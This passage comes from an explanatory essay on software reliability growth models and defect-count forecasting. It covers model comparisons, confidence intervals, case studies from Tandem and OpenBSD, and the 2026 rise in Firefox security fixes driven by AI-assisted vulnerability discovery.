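| 60 | 60 or more | none | none |

If the model is exactly right and the expected second count is 40, the actual count will fall between 35 and 45 about 60 percent of the time. Chance variation in that count alone can therefore easily produce estimates anywhere from 49 to 135, and the first count varies too.

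The estimate is uncertain because the formula divides by the difference between two uncertain counts. The expected difference is 20, and its standard deviation, which measures how far chance typically moves it from its average, is the square root of 60 + 40, or 10. About one time in 40, a team testing this product would find at least as many defects in the second period as in the first and would get no finite estimate.

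### Is the rate really falling?

Hossain and Dahiya (1993), in *Estimating the parameters of a non-homogeneous Poisson-process model for software reliability*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for the estimates of *a* and *b* to be finite, positive and unique. With exact discovery times, as we saw, the average discovery time must fall in the first half of the record. Jean derives the equivalent condition for counts, which treats each defect as if it were found at the midpoint of its period and averages those times. For counts of 60 and 40, the average is 0.9 periods, just below the halfway point of 1. For 60 and 60, it is exactly 1, so there is no finite estimate.

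Meeting this condition is weak evidence of anything, since a team that finds defects at a perfectly steady rate will meet it about half the time. The Laplace trend test is stricter. It measures whether the average discovery came earlier than chance would explain:

*u* = (average discovery time − *T*/2) ÷ (*s*/√*n*)

Here *n* is the number of defects and *s* is the standard deviation of a single discovery time if the discovery rate is steady. With exact times, *s* is *T*/√12, and with *k* periods of length 1, it is √((*k*² − 1)/12). If the rate is steady, *u* will be below −1.96 only about 2.5 percent of the time. The estimate is finite whenever *u* is negative, but *u* must be well below zero to be convincing evidence of a trend.

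For counts of 60 and 40, *u* is −2.0, so the evidence that the rate fell is only just convincing. Lyu's record of 24 failures in nine periods, which looks like a clear decline, gives −2.2. The invented eight-week record gives −4.5. The test can't show why the rate fell, but *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) recommends looking for a trend before fitting a model, because the models may not give reasonable results without one.

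Longer testing makes a finite estimate much more likely. Of Jean's simulated tests with 15 expected defects, 29 percent gave no finite estimate when testing stopped after half the defects should have turned up. When testing continued until 90 percent should have turned up, that share fell to about 1 percent, and with 100 expected defects it fell to zero.

### How to form an interval

The estimate is unstable because the discovery rate early in testing is close to *a* × *b*, so a larger *a* can make up for a smaller *b*. If there are 142 defects in total and testers find 46 percent of the remaining ones in each period, the expected counts for the first two periods are about 65 and 35. With 300 defects and 18 percent, they are about 55 and 45. The observed counts of 60 and 40 are halfway between, and chance could easily explain the difference from either pair.

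On a chart of *a* against *b*, the pairs that fit nearly as well as the best pair form a long, thin region. For one record of 86 failures, Jean found that the region was banana-shaped. The common shortcut, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, assumes an oval, so it can be badly misleading here. Jean suggests rewriting the discovery rate as e^(*c* + *dt*) and estimating *c* and *d* instead. This change made the region much closer to an oval.

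A safer method uses the likelihood directly. Given that the team found 100 defects, each value of *b* implies a probability for how they split between the periods. The method keeps every value of *b* that makes the observed split at least 15 percent as probable as the best value does. Dividing the number found by 1 − e^(−*bT*) for each of these values gives a range of totals. This range is an approximate 95 percent confidence interval, meaning that about 95 percent of intervals formed this way would contain the true total.

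| Record | Defects found | Estimated remaining | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of 60 and 40 | 100 | 80 | 25 to more than 5,000 |
| Eight weekly counts | 83 | 16 | 6 to 47 |

The two-period record gives an interval of 42 to 200, even though intervals built this way contain the true value only two times in three. The eight-week record contains fewer defects but gives a much narrower interval, because its discovery rate had fallen by about four fifths, compared with one third in the two-period record. A team that wants a better estimate therefore needs to keep testing until the discovery rate is low, by which point it needs the estimate least.

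Jean estimates the expected total number of defects, *a*, from a real record of 136 failures in a command and control system, collected over about 25 hours of running time. The estimate is 142, with an interval from 115 to 178. The interval includes totals below the 136 already found because *a* is the average that many similar projects would produce, and this project may have had more defects than average. The interval for the expected number remaining is 3 to 12.

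For the same reason, watching one product forever would not reveal *a* exactly. If the team eventually finds every findable defect and counts 180, it knows how many this product had, but the average for such products could still be anything from about 154 to 206. A team deciding whether to ship doesn't need that average, but the distinction matters for the standard precision formulas. Jean notes that these become accurate as the number of defects grows, not simply as time passes.

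Jean lists three sources of error in a forecast: future discoveries are partly random, the estimates of *a* and *b* are uncertain, and the model may be wrong. The intervals above allow only for uncertainty in the estimates. Jean considers a wrong model potentially the largest source of error.

### The rival models

Li, Dohi and Okamura report that more than 200 models have been published, in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Proportional Intensity-based Software Reliability Models with Covariates*. Most are variations on a few ideas. The table gives the expected number of defects found by time *t* under the main models.

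| Model | Expected number found by time *t* | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | *N*(1 − e^(−*φt*)) | *N* |
| Goel–Okumoto | *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)) | *a* |
| Delayed S-shaped | *a*[1 − (1 + *bt*)e^(−*bt*)] | *a* |
| Inflection S-shaped | *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)) ÷ (1 + *ψ*e^(−*bt*)) | *a* |
| Littlewood | *a*[1 − (*β*/(*β* + *t*))^*α*] | *a* |
| Musa–Okumoto | (1/*θ*) × ln(1 + *λ*₀*θt*) | No limit |
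| Power law | *kt*^*c*, with *c* between 0 and 1 | No limit |

In the Jelinski–Moranda model, testers find each of the *N* original defects at the same rate *φ*, and the overall discovery rate before the *i*th discovery is *φ*(*N* − *i* + 1). The overall rate is constant between discoveries and drops by *φ* with each fix, so every fix improves the product equally.

**The S-shaped models** allow for a slow start. In the delayed version, the discovery rate climbs until time 1/*b* and then falls. Huang, Lyu and Kuo, in *A Unified Scheme of Some Nonhomogenous Poisson Process Models for Software Reliability*, attribute the rise to testers learning their job. Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting*, attributes it to the time people need to trace a failure to its cause. The inflection version assumes that some defects hide others. If testers can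 reach a share *r* of the defects at the start, the parameter *ψ* is (1 − *r*)/*r*. If they can reach every defect, *ψ* is zero and the formula becomes Goel and Okumoto's.

In the **Musa–Okumoto** model, each discovery cuts the discovery rate by the same percentage, about 2 percent if *θ* is 0.02, so early fixes lower it much more than late ones. The rate never reaches zero, so the curve climbs more and more slowly but has no ceiling.

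The **power law** comes from data that J. T. Duane published in 1962 on several systems under development. On logarithmic scales, the average time between failures rose in nearly a straight line with cumulative operating time. Under the formula, doubling the testing time always multiplies the number of defects found by the same factor, 2^*c*.

In **Littlewood's model**, defects differ in how easy they are to find, and their individual rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers. A small *α* means the rates differ widely. Huang and colleagues list a "modified Duane model" with the same average curve. They also describe a simpler way to represent unequal defects, which is to add two Goel–Okumoto curves, one for easy defects and one for hard ones.

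Other models drop the assumption of perfect repairs. If each repair works with probability *p*, the rate before the *i*th discovery becomes *φ*[*N* − *p*(*i* − 1)]. With 100 defects and repairs that work 90 percent of the time, the team will record about 111 discoveries, because some defects are found again after a failed repair. Yim calls *p* the probability of an imperfect repair, but the formula makes sense only if *p* is the probability of a successful one, since the rate would never fall if *p* were 0.

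Yim's main objection to these models is that developers now update many products daily or weekly and add defects as they do, so no fixed total can be right. Modeling imperfect repairs doesn't solve this, because most of the new defects come with new features.

Models with measured effort replace *t* in the Goel–Okumoto formula with *W*(*t*), the total effort spent so far. One version assumes that effort levels off as a project winds down, so the discovery curve levels off below *a* because the testers stop before finding everything. If they stop when *b* × *W* is 2, they will have found 86 percent of the findable defects.

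Li and colleagues model the discovery rate as depending on several measurements, including processor hours and the hours people spent identifying failures. These models fitted four records from real projects better than eleven standard models did. Forecasting with such a model also requires forecasting future effort.

### Good fits with different totals

All five models below can match the counts of 60 and 40 exactly, so a team with only two counts has no statistical reason to prefer one over another. The table sets *α* to 1 for Littlewood's model.

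| Model | Total | Remaining | Expected in the third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed S-shaped | 116 | 16 | 12 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 180 | 80 | 27 |
| Littlewood | 300 | 200 | 29 |
| Musa–Okumoto | No limit | No limit | 30 |
| Power law | No limit | No limit | 35 |

A third count would help to rule out the delayed S-shaped model. It would hardly help to choose among the next three models, because their predictions for that count differ by 3, which is less than the variation of about 5 expected from chance alone. Yet the number of remaining defects is 80 under one of these models, 200 under another, and unlimited under the third.

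The eight-week record might seem long enough to settle the matter, especially since its counts fall so smoothly.

| Week | Observed | Goel–Okumoto | Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20.1 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 16 | 16.0 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 13 | 12.8 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 8 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 7 | 5 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

The Goel–Okumoto curve is visibly closer to the counts, but they are only about 1.6 times as probable under it as under the Musa–Okumoto curve, which is very weak evidence. Over the next eight weeks, the Goel–Okumoto curve predicts 14 more defects and the Musa–Okumoto curve predicts 29. Over the next year, they predict 16 and 91.

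Miller (1988) makes the same point with simulated data in *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*. Miller generated about 50 failures at a constant rate over 100 units of time, then fitted a straight line and a logarithmic curve to them. The scatter in the data was at least as large as the gap between the two, and both would probably have passed a statistical test. For the next 100 units, the straight line predicts 50 more failures and the logarithmic curve predicts about 27.

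### One family of models

There is a reason why such different formulas are so hard to tell apart. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, showed that many of them are special cases of a single model. It gives every defect its own discovery rate, *λ*ᵢ, and assumes that testers find defects independently and that programmers remove each one when it first appears. Testers find defect *i* by time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−*λ*ᵢ*t*), so the expected number found is the sum over all defects:

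*M*(*t*) = Σ (1 − e^(−*λ*ᵢ*t*))

Choosing a growth model therefore means choosing a pattern of rates. If all the rates are equal, the sum is the curve shared by Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, the sum is Littlewood's curve. As Littlewood's *α* grows very large, with *β* growing in proportion, the rates become nearly equal and the curve approaches Goel and Okumoto's. As *α* shrinks to zero, the curve approaches Musa and Okumoto's, and extending the same formula to negative values of *α* leads to the power law.

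The S-shaped models don't belong to this family. If effort is constant and defects are independent, the expected discovery rate can only fall, and its decline must slow over time. If a curve clearly starts slowly and then speeds up, one of those conditions didn't hold. Testers may have become more skilled or put in more hours, or some defects may have hidden others.

Near *α* = 0, the family passes smoothly from models with a finite total to models without one. The counts of 60 and 40 show how little a record may have to do with that difference. Littlewood's model can match them exactly with any of these values of *α*:

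| *α* | Estimated total | Expected in the third period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 29 |
| 0.1 | about 1,400 | 30 |
| 0.01 | about 12,000 | 30 |
| 0 (Musa–Okumoto) | No limit | 30 |

Miller concludes that there is "no sharp demarcation" between finite and infinite models when the data cover a finite time. An infinite model may even fit the data better than the finite model that produced them. Miller proposed treating the whole group as one model.

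No real program contains infinitely many defects. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* explains the unlimited totals as the result of repairs that introduce new defects. Miller's account explains them without new defects, because an infinite model can be a convenient approximation to a large, finite number of defects, most of them very hard to find. On that reading, a good fit by the Musa–Okumoto model means that the record contains almost no information about the total.

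### What happens when defects are unequal

The Goel–Okumoto estimate can be far too low when some defects are much harder to find than others. Suppose a product has 100 easy defects, which testers find at a rate of 1 per period, and 100 hard ones, which they find at a rate of 0.02. In the first period the testers should find about 63 easy defects and 2 hard ones, or 65 in all. In the second they should find about 23 and 2, or 25. From these counts, the two-count formula estimates a total of about 106 defects, which would leave about 16 unfound. The actual number remaining is about 110, of which 96 are hard.

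The mistake becomes apparent only slowly as testing continues. The next table compares the expected discoveries with those predicted by a Goel–Okumoto curve that passes through the first two counts.

| Period | Actual expected count | Goel–Okumoto prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Over these four periods the testers should find about 21 defects, but the prediction is 16. Chance could explain a difference that small. By the end of period 6 the curve implies that less than one defect remains, but about 89 do. The clue to this error is that the team keeps finding about two defects per period in the tail, instead of none. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, describes this as the usual pattern in reliability data, with a short initial decline followed by a long period at a low, constant rate.

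With steady effort, unequal defects always push the two-count estimate in the same direction. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance of finding defect *i* in one period if it is still there. The expected first count is Σ*p*ᵢ, and the expected drop from the first count to the second is Σ*p*ᵢ². Putting these into the formula gives

(Σ*p*ᵢ)² ÷ Σ*p*ᵢ²

which equals the number of defects if all the chances are the same and is smaller if they differ. Apart from chance, then, the formula gives a minimum for the total.

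Experiments have measured how much defects differ in the time they take to appear. Researchers ran a program on random inputs, fixed each defect as it appeared, then restored the original program and began again with new inputs. According to Miller's 1985 report, the first such experiment repeated this 50 times for each program. Repeating the process let researchers estimate how long each defect typically takes to appear, which they couldn't do from a single debugging history. *Software reliability* reports one such experiment. It found that the rates of individual errors varied widely and concluded that this invalidated many popular models. The failure rate fell by a roughly constant percentage with each correction, which is close to the pattern behind the Musa–Okumoto model.

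Miller (1988) doubts that every program follows that pattern, so the pattern may not settle the choice of model. If two modules each have rates that fall by a constant percentage from one defect to the next, the combined program's rates generally won't. The programs in the repeated experiments also differed markedly from one programmer to another.

The best-known evidence from software in use is a 1984 study by Edward Adams of IBM of how often defects in large products caused failures. About a third of the defects were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Ten years of testing on one machine would have about a 0.2 percent chance of finding a particular defect this rare. But if 5,000 customers ran the product all year, that defect would cause about one failure a year among them. Miller reports that R. W. Phillips, also of IBM, found a related pattern,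 in which the number of defects at each failure rate followed an inverse power of the rate. Rare defects therefore far outnumbered common ones. This pattern produces the power-law curve, which has no ceiling.

Adams also found that most of the benefit of preventive fixes came from a few frequent defects that were found early. Even a large number of remaining defects may therefore do little harm. In the example with 200 defects, the hard ones make up 88 percent of those remaining after two periods but only 12 percent of the remaining failure rate. *Estimating Software Reliability Using Size-biased Modelling* (2022) applies this idea by giving each bug a size, with larger bugs easier to find, and defining reliability as the probability that the combined size of the undetected bugs is below a small limit.

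This reassurance doesn't apply to training data. When a software defect is hard to find, it's usually because few users run into it, so it also causes few failures. A wrong answer in training data may be hard to find because it looks plausible to reviewers, yet a model can train on it as often as on any other item.

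## How well have these forecasts done on real software?

Researchers can test a forecast fairly by fitting the model to only the early part of an old record, then comparing its prediction with the defects found later. A close match to the data used to fit the model is much weaker evidence, as the diverging forecasts from the invented eight-week record showed.

Nagaraju and Fiondella complain that many papers fit a model to a complete record and then work out when the team should have released the product, although a real team has to decide before the record is complete. Hindsight made a large difference on their own record of 397 faults. Fitted to the whole record, the Goel–Okumoto model gave a release time that would have cost about 4 percent more than the best one, compared with 21 percent more for the first release time it gave as the data came in.

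A forecast of the next few discoveries is easy to check, but checking an estimate of the defects remaining at release requires following the product for long enough afterwards.

### Four releases at Tandem

Wood did this for parts of four Tandem releases. Each week, from the day developers handed over the software until the quality assurance group approved it, Wood recorded the new defects and the processor hours the tests had used. Wood counted only defects serious enough that a customer would need a fix soon, because testers rarely reported lesser ones. To keep the real figures confidential, Wood multiplied all the defect counts by the same factor, which made the total for Release 1 exactly 100. This kept the proportions the same, but outsiders can't work out how much chance variation to expect without the real counts.

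Wood mostly used the Goel–Okumoto model, fitted by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the running total. The table compares the predictions at the end of testing with the defects that customers and Tandem staff found in the first year. It also shows the predictions that maximum likelihood would have given from the same data.

| Release | Found in testing | Predicted remaining, least squares | Predicted remaining, maximum likelihood | Found in first year |
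|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 22 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 68 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 17 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 20 | 9 |

The least squares predictions were very close for Releases 1, 3 and 4, but eight times too high for Release 2. Very few customers used Release 2, a preliminary version, so its defects had little chance of being found. Release 3 was much the same software with some additions, and their test periods overlapped.

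Wood therefore treated Releases 2 and 3 as one product that gained new code partway through testing. This method fits separate curves to the data from before and after the addition, then adjusts the discovery times to what they would probably have been if all the code had been present from the start. The method predicted 33 remaining defects, and people found 28 in the first year.

Release 4 needed a different adjustment. Other groups at Tandem were reporting many of its defects, so Wood added their test hours to the total. Wood made these changes during testing, when the differences between releases were already clear, but concedes that no single method worked for every release. Wood also preferred least squares partly because it matched the field results slightly better. A team using maximum likelihood would have expected twice as many defects from Release 4. The close matches therefore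 somewhat overstate how accurate the forecasts were, since nobody fixed the whole method in advance and applied it to all four releases.

### When the estimates settled

Managers won't believe a model that estimates 50 remaining defects one week and 200 the next. Wood's rule of thumb was that the estimated total should change by no more than 10 percent a week. Wood reported that the estimates settled after about 60 percent of the test weeks, or 70 percent of the test hours, though Release 3 took longer.

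| Release | Earliest total listed (share of test hours used) | Total at roughly 80% of hours | Total at end of testing | Found by end of first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 (58%) | 129 | 133 | 134 |
| 2 | 203 (65%) | 179 | 184 | 128 |
| 3 | 163 (71%) | 107 | 84 | 81 |
| 4 | 84 (53%) | 44 | 52 | 51 |

A week before the first total shown for Release 3, the calculation gave an estimated total of 5,000. Expressing the test hours as a percentage of planned hours changed the estimate to 400, although a change of units shouldn't affect it. The software evidently had trouble finding the best fit.

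The 10 percent rule is a weak safeguard. The estimate for Release 1 never moved by more than 10 percent in a week from week 10 to week 17, but it rose from 98 to 139 over that period. A manager who relied on the week 10 estimate would have expected 23 more defects, but testers and customers found 59 more.

### Hours, weeks and rival models

Test hours worked much better than calendar time. With calendar weeks, Wood couldn't get an estimate for Release 4 until week 15, when the estimated total was 457 defects. By week 19 it had dropped to 85. With test hours, the estimates over the same five weeks stayed between 48 and 52, and 51 defects were eventually found.

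The number of tests run was also a poor measure. For Release 3, it led to a final estimate of 132 total defects, compared with 84 using test hours and 81 actually found. The testers ran many short automated tests early on, so the number of tests rose faster than the amount of testing. Wood also tried counting repeated tests at half their hours, since they seemed less likely to find anything new. This made the final estimate for Release 1 worse, raising it from 133 to 159.

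Wood found a shortcut that worked, which was to fit the model to all problem reports instead of waiting for developers to pick out the new defects. For Release 2, the model predicted 278 reports. About 62 percent of the reports so far had been new defects, which implied 171 defects in total, close to the 184 from the sorted data.

Wood fitted nine models to Release 1. Two of them, both variants of Goel–Okumoto, gave the same answer as the original. The others disagreed widely about how many defects remained at the end of testing:

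| Model | Predicted remaining |
|---|---|
| Delayed S-shaped | 2 |
| Yamada Raleigh (S-shaped, allows for test effort) | 11 |
| Gompertz (S-shaped) | 12 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 33 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 60 |
| Yamada exponential (allows for test effort) | 113 |
| Littlewood | 362 |
| Found in first year | 34 |

The Musa–Okumoto model doesn't predict a finite total number of defects, so Wood used its estimate for the point at which the Goel–Okumoto model predicted that 90 percent of the remaining defects would have been found. That choice may partly explain the Musa–Okumoto model's fairly good result.

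A one-year count can't refute Littlewood's model, however poor its forecast looks here. If most of the 362 defects were very hard to find, customers would have met few of them in a year. Wood did expect the first-year counts to be close to the final ones, because later discoveries roughly balanced open reports that turned out not to be new defects. The Release 1 result is good evidence that the Goel–Okumoto model predicted how many defects customers would report, which is what a support department needs to know, but weaker evidence that only about 33 defects remained.

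### Testing one forecast at a time

Ten years before Wood's report, *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* (Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood, 1986) proposed ways for users to find out which of several competing forecasts to trust. *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models* (Abdel-Ghaly, 1986), a doctoral thesis that Littlewood supervised, gives detailed results. One of its main examples is a record of 136 failures that John Musa had published. Abdel-Ghaly fitted ten models to the first 35 gaps between failures and used each to forecast the next gap. Abdel-Ghaly then added the actual gap to the data and made a new forecast with each model, repeating this until the end of the record.

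Each forecast gives a probability for every possible waiting time until the next failure. One way to check the forecasts is to calculate, for each failure, the forecast probability that it would arrive at least as early as it did. If the forecasts are sound, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many low values mean that failures keep coming sooner than forecast, so the model is too optimistic.

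Passing this check doesn't show that a forecaster is good. Miller suggested a deliberately crude one that uses the average of the last two gaps as the expected length of the next. It passed easily because its predictions were too long about as often as they were too short. A second check scores each model by multiplying together the probabilities it gave to the gaps that actually occurred. Even the Jelinski–Moranda model, which had failed the first check, scored about six million times as high as Miller's forecaster.

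Littlewood's model ranked first of the ten on the second check, and Goel–Okumoto ranked eighth. The actual gaps were about 1,300 times as probable under Littlewood's model as under Goel–Okumoto. That advantage averages only about 7 percent per forecast over 101 forecasts, so it would have been hard to see in a short record.

Goel–Okumoto and Jelinski–Moranda were both too optimistic. The table shows how the Jelinski–Moranda estimate changed as failures accumulated.

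| Failures so far | Estimated total | Estimated remaining | Further failures in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | 15 | 96 |
| 60 | 77 | 17 | 76 |
| 80 | 99 | 19 | 56 |
| 100 | 106 | 6 | 36 |
| 120 | 133 | 13 | 16 |

The estimated total stayed a little above the number of failures already found, and the count repeatedly passed it. This appears to be the same record from which Jean estimated a total of 142, since both contain 136 failures in about 25 hours. These low estimates are a good reason to distrust the estimate of 142 too.

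Abdel-Ghaly analyzed 18 records of failure times and 11 of failure counts, and concluded that there was no universal "best buy". The Jelinski–Moranda family, which includes Goel–Okumoto, predicted less accurately than other models on most of the records. This is compatible with Wood's results because the two tested different forecasts. Wood compared predicted totals with a year of field reports, while Abdel-Ghaly tested predictions of the next failure. Abdel-Ghaly warns that a model can be good at one kind of prediction and poor at another.

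The best model can also change partway through a failure record. After 95 failures, the second check favored Jelinski–Moranda by 6.5 to one over the Littlewood–Verrall model, which treats the failure rate after each repair as random. Twenty failures later, the same check favored Littlewood–Verrall by more than 500 to one.

If a model's forecasts are wrong in a consistent way, a team may be able to improve them through recalibration, which means measuring the bias in past forecasts and correcting the next one for it. *Forecasting Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 1989) shows that this can sometimes make forecasts more accurate. A bias that keeps changing can't be reliably corrected this way.

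### Vulnerabilities in OpenBSD

Security researchers have asked whether people are running out of vulnerabilities to find in old software. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, responded in 2006 with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years to the versions that introduced them.

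Ozment and Schechter found that 87 of the 140 vulnerabilities were already in the first version they studied, from May 1998. Code added later distorts many discovery curves by introducing new vulnerabilities, and following only these 87 avoids that problem. They found strong evidence that the discovery rate for these old vulnerabilities was falling, though slowly. The median lifetime of these vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years.

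OpenBSD releases a new version about every six months, so we can use the counts for each version to roughly test the forecasts. People found 39 of the old vulnerabilities during the first five versions, 33 during the next five and 15 during the last five. Fitting the Goel–Okumoto model to the first ten versions gives an estimated total of about 320 and predicts 30 more discoveries in the last five, twice the actual number. Fitting it to all fifteen lowers the estimated total to about 128.

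The Laplace test would have given a reason to distrust the earlier forecast. Its value was −0.6 after ten versions, which is no real evidence of a decline, and −3.0 after fifteen. Five years of reports were too few for a useful estimate, even for a widely studied product.

The later decline doesn't by itself show that vulnerabilities were running out, either. Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports don't record how many people were looking, for how long, or how skilled they were. The rate would have fallen if researchers had lost interest in the old code. Ozment and Schechter also counted some groups of related vulnerabilities as one, which they say may have made the decline look steeper.

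In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020, for a total of 263 vulnerabilities. They concluded that 22 years of data reinforce the original finding that OpenBSD becomes more secure with age.

### Learning from other projects

A team with a short record might reuse the growth model and discovery rate, *b*, from a similar earlier project. *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling* (Kim, Ryu and Baik, 2025) describes earlier attempts to do this. Xie and colleagues tried it on a single hand-picked dataset. Rana and colleagues extended the idea to automotive software but did not disclose their data. Neither group gave a systematic way to choose the earlier project. The idea is sensible, but there is therefore little public evidence on how well a borrowed *b* works.

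Kim and colleagues instead trained a neural network on simulated projects. They generated discovery curves from four growth models with random parameters, added a little noise, and selected the curves most like the early record of the project they wanted to forecast. They trained the network to predict the next point on a curve from the previous eight, then fed its predictions back in to forecast further ahead.

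The test used 60 real records, with the second half of each hidden. It compared the network's forecast with that of a standard growth curve, chosen from six as the best fit to the first half. The network's error was at least 5 percent lower on 38 records, the standard curve's was at least 5 percent lower on 21, and the two tied on one. The median error was 11.9 percent for the network and 15.5 percent for the standard curves. The network also did better than a network trained on real records from other projects.

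These percentages overstate the forecasts' accuracy because they measure error in the running total, which includes defects the team had already found. Suppose a team finds 80 defects in the first half and another 20, at a steady pace, in the second half. A halfway forecast that nobody will find any more would have an average error of only about 11 percent. The records also leave out any defects found after data collection stopped, so the test can't show whether either method would have estimated the remaining defects correctly.

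A likely explanation for the network's advantage is that the curve that best fits the first half of the data often isn't the one that best predicts the second half. The advantage doesn't show that growth models have the wrong shape, because the network learned from curves that those models produced.

### Forecasting without a fixed total

Growth models may not suit services that developers change constantly. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* examines seven years of monthly outage counts at machine-learning services with billions of users. It compares TimesFM, a foundation model trained on many kinds of time series, with three simple forecasts: the previous month's count, an average of recent months, and an autoregressive model, which predicts each month from a weighted sum of earlier ones.

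Over the six years used for testing, TimesFM had the smallest average error in forecasting next month's total, but it beat a six-month moving average by only 1.3 percent. In the last two years, when the counts were steadier, the best moving average had the smallest error, and TimesFM's was about 15 percent larger. A very simple method can therefore be hard to beat when there is no strong trend.

Yim did not run any growth models as forecasters, but considers one-parameter curves too simple for such a service. That criticism doesn't quite apply to the Goel–Okumoto model, which has two parameters. But operational mistakes also cause outages, and programmers can't eliminate these by fixing a finite set of defects. A forecast of next month's outages may help with staffing, but it doesn't estimate how many defects remain.

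### When to rely on a forecast

Wood defends growth models on practical grounds. A company has to choose a shipping date and staff its support desk even without a perfect estimate, and the Tandem forecasts had usually settled before managers needed them. Littlewood and his coauthors were more skeptical in 1986. Because competing models can produce very different forecasts, they wanted users to compare the models on each product's own record instead of relying on general reputation.

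The skeptics seem right that success on one product doesn't guarantee success on the next, given how often Wood had to change the method. But their remedy needs a long record and tests forecasts of the next failures, while a team deciding whether to ship may want to know how many defects remain. A company with several finished releases can do something closer to what Wood did. It can choose one method, apply it unchanged to each old release using only the data available at the time, and compare the forecasts with the defects customers later reported.

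The successful Tandem forecasts shared some helpful conditions. Wood had records of test hours and could separate new defects from repeat reports. When new code or other groups' testing disturbed the record, Wood knew enough to adjust for it. For Releases 1, 3 and 4, testers had already found about three quarters or more of the estimated total by the end of testing, so the model had to extrapolate only the last part of the curve. Enough customers then used the software to reveal the remaining defects, which did not happen with Release 2. Wood also expected an estimate to remain stable only as long as the test process did.

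## What happens to a forecast when a better detector arrives?

A forecast from a discovery curve assumes that people will keep looking for defects in the same way. For many programs this stopped being true in early 2026, when AI models became good at finding security defects. Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, has one of the clearest records. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, by Mozilla engineers, includes a chart of security fixes by month. Willison (2026) wrote out the numbers in a blog post with the same title.

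| Month | Security defects fixed |
|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 21.5 |
| January 2026 | 25 |
| February 2026 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

These are fixes, counted when Mozilla shipped them, so the defects may have turned up some weeks earlier.

### What the 2025 record could support

The monthly counts for 2025 ranged from 17 to 31 and showed no clear trend. They varied about as much as counts from a steady Poisson process would. The Laplace test statistic is −0.8, which is not convincing evidence of a decline.

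The Goel–Okumoto model still gives a finite estimate, because the average fix date was slightly before the middle of the year. The fitted total is about 1,700, of which about 1,450 would have remained at the end of December. But the 95 percent interval for the number remaining starts at about 320 and has no upper limit, so the record didn't justify any finite estimate of the total.

Mozilla shipped 585 fixes from January to April. Extending the earlier average would have given a forecast of 86, and the fitted curve predicts 77.

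The surge therefore refuted the forecast of the discovery rate, but not the estimate of 1,450 remaining defects. It does little to support that estimate, since almost any number above 600 would also have been consistent with the surge. A discovery curve can be flat because programmers add defects to a small stock as fast as testers find them, or because testers have found very little of a huge stock. In both cases the rate stays at about 20 a month only while the search stays the same.

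### Where the 423 fixes came from

The surge began with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the model found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. Anthropic's researchers scanned nearly 6,000 files of code and sent Mozilla 112 reports, some of them about less serious defects. Mozilla then built its own system, in which a model searches a given file for a defect, then writes and runs a test to check whether it is real. Once the system worked, Mozilla could replace the model with a stronger one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

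Mozilla divided April's fixes by source. The three figures of 37 are approximate because Mozilla gave their total, 111, and said the split was roughly equal.

| Source | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

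Mozilla's AI system accounts for about four fifths of the total. The remaining 78 or so are more than three times the 2025 average, and some of the outsiders were probably using AI too. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning an attacker could trigger them through normal browsing.

Mozilla credits the increase to the new model and to better techniques for steering models and filtering their output. It also ran many searches in parallel. Without a record of computing time, nobody outside Mozilla can work out how much of the increase came from a better detector and how much from more effort.

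One of the defects Mozilla described had been in the code for 15 years, and another for 20. Mozilla chose its published examples somewhat arbitrarily, so they don't show the typical age, but they show that serious defects remained after two decades of testing.

### A faster search or a wider one

In the Goel–Okumoto model, the discovery rate is *b* times the number of defects remaining. A better detector can increase this rate by finding the same defects faster, which raises *b*, or by making more defects findable, which raises *a*, the expected total number of findable defects.

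A fuzzer feeds a program many partly random inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzers missed one Firefox defect for years that appeared only when a web page used an unusual table setting and added more than 65,535 rows. Mozilla also reports that fuzzing rarely finds ways out of the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. A curve fitted to a fuzzer's discoveries will leave most such defects out of *a*, the estimated total number of defects.

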